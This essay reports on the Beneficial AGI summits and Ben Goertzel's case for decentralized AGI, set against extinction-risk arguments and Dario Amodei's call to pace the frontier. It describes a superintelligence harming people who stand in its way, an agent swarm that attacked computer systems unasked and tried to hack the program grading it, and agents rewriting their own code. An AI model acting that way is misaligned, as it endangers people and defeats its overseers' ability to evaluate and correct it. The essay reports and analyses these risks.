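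Wood calls people who assume that any worldwide effort will fail "miserabilists", and people who think collaboration can succeed "activists". He also expects restraint to become easier once people have a safer product to switch to. He compares this to clean energy, which spreads faster when it is cheaper than coal than when people have to make sacrifices for it. The safer products might include Bengio's "Scientist AI" and other systems without wills of their own, and Wood hopes that AI running on SingularityNET's new blockchain will join them. He concedes that the comparison is too simple, since powerful interests will resist the change. The comparison also holds only if the safer AI is about as good as the dangerous kind, and Goertzel himself aims to build an autonomous AGI, not a tool.

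### Glenn at the United Nations

Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, who has been trying to get governments to act, told the summit about a long series of meetings with United Nations officials and advisers. In May 2025 the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, made up of the Assembly's former presidents, accepted a report it had commissioned on governing the transition to AGI. The report argues that work on national and international controls must begin at once, because AGI could arrive before 2030 and the controls will take years to build. The council later proposed a special session of the General Assembly on four threats to peace, including AGI.

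Wood presents this as proof that patient diplomacy works, but he isn't a neutral judge. The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) lists him as co-chair of the project's British branch. The council consists of former office-holders and cannot commit any government, so its support is much weaker than a vote by the Assembly would be.

Glenn often compares AGI with nuclear weapons. Critics said that nothing could be done about those either, but negotiators went on to cut the stockpiles. Those negotiators dealt with a few states and with materials that inspectors could count. The summit's hosts want thousands of groups to hold the code for AGI, which would make a treaty harder to enforce.

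Glenn treats the two approaches as compatible. In *Mini Trip Report* (2025), he writes that the people he met in Istanbul tend to expect AGI to produce the greatest concentration of power in history unless "some decentralized approaches and international coordination succeed". Goertzel wrote the foreword to Glenn's book on global governance of AGI.

### Berg and ASI:Chain

Chris Berg, an economist at RMIT University in Melbourne, proposed relying less on governments. People who want more freedom have usually tried to change the law, or to change public opinion so that the law follows. Berg's third way is to build technology that makes people freer directly, as encryption and contraception have done.

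Berg thinks AI and blockchains go further because they can create the institutions an economy depends on, such as contracts, courts, property rights and insurance markets. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets people prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) runs its rules and votes as programs on a blockchain. Good institutions help people invent good technology, which they can use to build better institutions. This loop isn't guaranteed to be beneficial, since a government can use the same tools to build better surveillance. Wood wanted to ask Berg for the best real examples of DAOs, because many former enthusiasts had tried them and been disappointed.

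On the third morning, Goertzel presented the developer release of ASI:Chain, the alliance's blockchain for AI. It gave programmers a test network to experiment with and was not yet open to the public.

Many blockchains process transactions one after another, which is slow if thousands of AI programs are trading data at once. ASI:Chain uses software by Greg Meredith based on the rho calculus, a mathematical language for processes that run side by side and send each other messages. This lets transactions that don't affect each other run at the same time. The chain is divided into "shards", smaller networks that can each use a different method of reaching agreement. Its smart contracts can include AI programs written in MeTTa, the language of Goertzel's Hyperon project.

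Wood came away hopeful that ASI:Chain would reduce the advantage that big technology companies get from their size, but he gives no measurements. He criticizes existing blockchains partly because they cannot respond in under a millisecond. Light travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so computers on different continents could not agree on a transaction that quickly. A shard whose machines were all close together might manage it, but it would be less decentralized. A tamperproof record of an AI program's actions also does not necessarily explain them.

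Faezeh Habibi, a doctoral student at the Rochester Institute of Technology, gave a talk that dealt more directly with how AI systems learn. Developers train most neural networks by backpropagation, which measures the error in the final output and sends corrections back through every layer. In predictive coding, each layer instead adjusts itself to reduce errors in the layer next to it. Supporters say this leaves more of the network idle at any moment, which saves energy and may make the network easier to interpret.

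### An unconference in half a day

Wood never got to ask Berg or Yampolskiy his questions. Talks overran and the organizers had left no time for audience questions, so he planned to raise his at the unconference. The unconference had filled most of two days in Panama, but it lasted half a day in Istanbul because ordinary presentations took up the third morning.

An app was supposed to let people propose and discuss sessions, but it muddled the time zones. The organizers instead put up a sheet of paper near the reception desk, which made it hard to see how the sessions fitted together. One attendee called the result "very poor". Wood had also sat through some talks wondering why he was wasting his time, though he found the conversations between sessions perhaps the best part of the event. He concluded that "decentralisation is hard!" He was describing the difficulty of getting just a couple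 of hundred well-disposed people into the right rooms, which is relevant to any plan for thousands of strangers to govern AGI.

### The hackathon

A remote programming contest ran alongside the summit. Beyond The Code & Wada's *BGI25 Hackathon* shows that 187 people registered, and the organizers planned eight prizes, two for each of four themes. An unsigned post on the alliance's forum, *What kind of problems did the winning projects actually tackle*, describes six "featured" projects but does not list who won which prize.

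All six were ordinary applications. Chatly, an online safety tool for young people, gives children, parents and teachers a shared view of what it does. True North helps Kenyans understand policy documents and send comments to policymakers. LATAM Synapse promotes calmer material on social media, and Investra has people review AI-written financial advice before it goes public. 4YEO makes heritage archives searchable and lets readers trace the sources, and Oríkì helps communities preserve endangered knowledge on their own terms.

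The contest also put the word "beneficial" into practice by requiring teams to say which community they were helping and to record possible misuse alongside their code, according to *You keep saying “beneficial AGI in practice”*, another post on the forum. A third, *What actually made this hackathon different*, says every featured project has a "pilot path" into schools, museums or similar places. A pilot path is a plan for a trial, and there is no public evidence so far that any trial took place.

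### After Istanbul

There is no sign of a third summit in 2026. AGI Society's *Events* lists AGI-26, held in San Francisco from 27 to 30 July, which is part of Goertzel's older research series. Almost twenty months passed between Panama and Istanbul, and a similar gap would put the next meeting in mid-2027, so the summit series may not have ended.

Besides giving grants, BGI Nexus has run a survey on AI ethics and safety. The coordinators hope to use the answers in research and policy discussions, and to guide SingularityNET's own work.

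In 2026 Goertzel began to set up OpenBGI, an organization to keep AGI open. In his post that spring, he wrote that the body meant to put the technology to use was "not yet built". He was looking for investors, researchers and experienced executives, including some from finance and defence. SingularityNET would develop the code with OpenBGI and supply the decentralized network, as well as tokens where needed. The code would include predictive-coding networks of the kind Habibi described.

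Goertzel also makes a commercial case for openness. A government or drug company that builds on somebody else's AGI is making a long-term commitment that one board decision or takeover could undo. He expects such customers to prefer a system that they can inspect and nobody can redirect. In the post he promises a wider appeal to volunteers and developers, but he does not mention the summits.

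## The organizers' argument against the extinction-risk view

Goertzel argues against the extinction-risk view mostly in essays and interviews, and he speaks for himself rather than for the summits. Speakers in Panama and Istanbul ranged from José Cordeiro, who says he has no fear of AI, to Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence.

The best-known statement of the view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing its goals, and that nobody sees what goals develop. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who left many surviving children. People understand this and use contraception anyway. A superintelligence could likewise know exactly what its makers wanted and not care. Almost any goal is easier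 to reach with more energy and materials and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so people could die because they were in the way.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, published a month before the Istanbul summit, Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out extinction, but he objects to the step from "AGI might kill everyone" to "AGI almost certainly will". He says Yudkowsky's camp used to justify this step by arguing that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never care about humans. Goertzel thinks that is probably true but irrelevant, because nobody picks minds at random. He says people will build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

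That answers the argument about random minds better than the argument about training. Evolution also shaped human minds through a nonrandom process, selecting for reproduction over millions of years, and still produced people who use contraception.

Goertzel also writes that Yudkowsky and Soares treat beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader commented on the post that the pair's claim covers only superintelligence built with something like current technology. The claim might therefore not apply to a fundamentally different design, but Hyperon may not be different enough, since it includes neural networks and its newest agents run on LLMs.

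The deeper dispute is about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replies that in practice intelligence and values develop together. He cites mammals, which are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more caring, and humans, who can feel for creatures quite unlike themselves. But mammals also nurse their young, so their caring may come from parenthood rather than intelligence, and an AI has no history of raising young. He also points out that training changes how LLMs behave, which suggests that developers can teach values. If so, different training could presumably make an equally capable model cruel, which is roughly what the thesis predicts.

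Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading" when he debated Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Shapira split the thesis into three claims: that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, that such minds are common among possible minds, and that people will actually build one. Goertzel said that such a mind is probably possible, that he was less sure how common such minds are, and that only the third claim matters. He therefore more or less accepts the thesis but denies that much follows from it about the machines people will build.

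Goertzel told Shapira that making an AGI compassionate should be no harder than other major feats of engineering, and compared it with bringing up children. He has five, and he described the three adults as "pretty nice people". Shapira answered that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was there from the start. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn, so AI developers have to provide that capacity as well as the upbringing. He proposes building a system with motives at its core and compassion among its top goals, then having it mature by doing useful work with people.

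His team had not yet tried the whole recipe, and its OmegaClaw agents still lacked a sophisticated goal system. The agents sometimes misread what a user wanted. They also sometimes broke themselves by rewriting their own code badly, so the team now has each agent test changes on a clone first.

A machine that can rewrite its code might also rewrite its values. Goertzel says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate, well-designed superintelligence would stay compassionate. The argument treats stable values as a fixed point, meaning that a mind with those values would choose to become a successor with the same values. Roughly, the superintelligence could simulate each change before making it and reject any that would damage its goals.

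A system that has just reached human level couldn't run such simulations, and he has no proof that its values would last. He also can't show that a superintelligence that started out cruel would become kind. "I've tried to convince myself it's the case and haven't quite managed to yet," he told Shapira. A cruel superintelligence might use the same simulations to stay cruel.

Shapira's other objection was about conflict. He expects AI's ability to achieve goals to grow in a similar way to the number of transistors on a chip, which keeps doubling under Moore's law. Faster chips needn't hurt anyone, but agents pursuing goals share one "game board", where one agent's success can rule out another's. Goertzel called this "childish and irrelevant". He thinks competing for goals and resources is a human habit that a superintelligence would probably outgrow. He said he could beat his five-year-old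 daughter and her friends at every playground game, but that this hardly sums up what he has achieved in life. The comparison is less reassuring than he means it to be, since his daughter is safe with him because he loves her, and he and Shapira were arguing over whether a superintelligence would feel anything similar about people.

### Whether anyone can or should slow down

In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel called halting AGI development "next to impossible". He thinks that scaring people about AGI will either drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous developers will do it, or lead to regulations that give control to a small elite.

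Goertzel also wants AGI soon because it could cure diseases that are killing people now, and because he thinks humanity may destroy itself with nuclear or biological weapons if it doesn't get help. Shapira asked him about an imaginary dial that would halve the time every group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." But halving everyone's time wouldn't change who gets there first. It would bring the cures sooner and leave everyone half as long for safety work.

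Whether delay is worth it depends on how dangerous the wait would be. Suppose that AGI built today has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, that other causes add a 0.2% chance each year, and that an AGI that goes well would end those other dangers. Humanity would have about a 98% chance (0.998¹⁰) of surviving a ten-year wait, so waiting would improve the overall odds if it cut AGI's own risk below about 8.2%. If other causes instead added a 2% chance each year, the chance of surviving the decade would be only 82%, compared with 90% from building AGI at once, and even perfect safety work couldn't make up for the delay. Goertzel told Shapira that he couldn't put a believable number on any of this, and answered π percent when asked for his probability of doom. Without such numbers, it is hard to defend either his preference for speed or a long delay on these grounds alone.

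The call to slow down became harder to dismiss in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company made it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

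Amodei proposed slowing progress rather than halting it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes that one or two extra years of study could greatly reduce the risk. Others want more time. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

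Goertzel replied to Amodei two days after the essay appeared. He conceded that the people he was criticizing were practical, worked on real systems, and said much that was reasonable. But he thought their sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He argued that evolution gave people both selfish and cooperative instincts, and that living among millions of strangers makes the two harder to reconcile, so people tell themselves flattering stories about their motives. He included himself in this.

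Reed Albergotti (2026) has a similar suspicion but doesn't base it on psychology. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, he notes that a race to spend billions on ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch. But Amodei could have mixed motives and still be right about the swarm. Goertzel's theory gives some support to pacing, because he thinks groups usually turn to evil when they struggle with one another over limited resources, and an agreement that eased the race would ease that struggle. Some people who want rapid progress also favour pacing. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

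Goertzel has a stronger case when he doubts that a slowdown will happen. Stephen Downes's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic itself as saying that a pause by one lab would only change who was in front. According to Goertzel, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call, but the White House pushed back and Beijing denounced it as fearmongering.

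Goertzel also wants a slowdown, but at a later stage. He expects human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, and he considers the period between AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous. He told Shapira that if his team does its job well, its AGI will not upgrade itself as fast as it can. He dreads a race in which an American AI and a Chinese AI each rewrite themselves to get ahead of the other. But a less careful rival could overtake a cautious AGI, just as it could overtake a cautious company. Preventing that would require some form of the coordination he thinks the world's governments can't manage.

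### Whether many owners are safer than one

Goertzel would counter that danger by spreading AGI among many parties. He argues that most stories of doom begin with a single developer, and that an AGI is less likely to serve one narrow and destructive goal if thousands or millions of people with different interests help to build and govern it. Open-source software is often safer because many people can find and fix its flaws, and he expects the same of shared AGI. Given the realistic alternatives, he would rather see groups in every country working with human-level AGI than have Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each control one.

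The comparison with software works for accidents, but someone who has altered an open AGI to do harm will not install the repaired version. Wood's proposal to control the developers before they build AGI also becomes harder to carry out as their number grows. For example, if 1,000 independent groups each had a 0.1% chance of releasing a disastrous system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

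That matters less if everyone else could contain the damage. Goertzel hopes that decentralized superintelligences would form a "mindplex", something between a mind and a society, whose members share thoughts directly. He argues that they would cooperate because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that hide them. This gives the machines a reason to cooperate with one another, but not obviously a reason to include people. Goertzel admitted to Shapira that a mindplex could be malevolent, and that "there can be bad decentralized things". His hopes for decentralization therefore depend on the individual AIs having good values.

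Decentralized ownership also doesn't guarantee shared power, because token votes favour the rich. In a made-up example, a network has 1,000 members and a million voting tokens. Ten members hold 51,000 tokens each, and the other 990 share the remaining 490,000, or about 495 each. The members vote on whether to shut down an AI that is profitable but may be dangerous. If the ten large holders vote to keep it running and everybody else votes to shut it down, it stays on by 510,000 votes to 490,000.

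| Voting rule | Keep running | Shut down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 10 (1%) | 990 (99%) | Shut down |
| One token, one vote | 510,000 (51%) | 490,000 (49%) | Keep running |

The large holders might not need most of the tokens to win a vote. If they held 34% and half of the other tokens went unused, they would outvote the rest by 34 to 33.

The draft AGI constitution that Goertzel wrote with Anneloes Smitsman and colleagues includes reputation scores, which could correct this. Suppose the network multiplies each member's tokens by a score between 0 and 1. If the large holders score 0.5 and everyone else 0.8, the large holders lose by 392,000 to 255,000 and the AI shuts down. But large holders may also have the most time and money to spend on earning a good reputation. If they score 0.9 and the others 0.6, they win by 459,000 to 294,000. The outcome depends on who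 sets the scores, so anyone who wants to control the network has a reason to take over the scoring.

### Whether LLMs can produce AGI

How much this matters in practice depends partly on who builds AGI first. In Istanbul, according to Mindplex, Goertzel said that scaling up LLMs would not produce AGI, because they lack people's creativity and ability to correct their own errors. He expected a mixture of designs to succeed within a few years. But he told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that LLMs could take over about 95% of human jobs, since most jobs need no fundamental inventiveness.

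His forecasts for human-level AGI have moved around within a fairly steady range:

| Occasion | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Panama summit, 2024 | Plausible in 3 to 8 years | 2027–2032 |
| Reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Around 2029, possibly a little sooner | About 2029 |
| Istanbul summit, October 2025 | 2 to 15 years, with 10 to 15 pessimistic | 2027–2040 |
| OpenBGI post, May 2026 | As soon as 12 to 18 months, easily 36 to 48 | 2027–2030 |
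| Debate with Shapira, 2026 | About 2029 | 2027–2032 |

None of these forecasts has failed yet, but an earlier one looks worse. In about 2007 he gave talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He says the world didn't try, which is true of funding, but that condition makes the forecast hard to test.

Goertzel's predictions about method have been less accurate. In May 2026 he argued that LLMs were nearing their limits and that their reasoning over long tasks was improving slowly. By September Amodei was warning that progress had become dangerously fast, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model handled unfamiliar game worlds by writing down the rules as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer moves than the median person tested. Goertzel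 had argued that developers would need to add this kind of symbolic reasoning to LLMs. In Goertzel's defense, Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it.

Goertzel's AGI Society reviewed Astra that month and did not think the scores settled whether it was AGI. It noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one model with another's results, because a stronger internal model found OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Astra helped check it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that he expected Astra to fail at trivial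 things an eight-year-old can do.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. He fears that the same methods will make AI good at anything people can test, including building better AI.

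By contrast, Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that a true AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide the work over several months. That is a fair point about AGI, but it gives less support to Goertzel's claim that LLMs only recombine what people have fed into them, because nobody had a proof to feed in.

Goertzel has a better defence. He told Shapira that LLMs do well in mathematics because developers pair them with a program that checks the proofs. Claude's proof was written in a language made for such checking, so on that view the successful system was already a hybrid. But if an LLM with a proof checker and some stored notes counts as a hybrid, then every leading company is building hybrids, and nobody can use the claim that LLMs alone won't produce AGI to predict which company or design will produce it.

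Hyperon has no comparable result. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, an August 2026 post, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as "not yet an AGI". He proposes to improve it by having groups of agents add one mechanism at a time from his and other people's research, test the new version against the old, and keep the addition only if it helps. While planning this, his team realized it had no set of tests for measuring progress towards general intelligence, so he sketched ten test environments for the agents to build, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science lab. Goertzel says the success of the whole process "remains to be demonstrated". The agents run on LLMs, so his alternative to the big companies' method currently depends on that method.

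The plan is also a form of the self-improvement that Amodei thinks developers should pursue very carefully, if at all. Goertzel wants humans to choose the direction, set limits on what the agents may do and reject changes that trouble them ethically. He also wants a hundred teams to run the loop at once, each with its own version, and any one of them could carelessly drop those safeguards.
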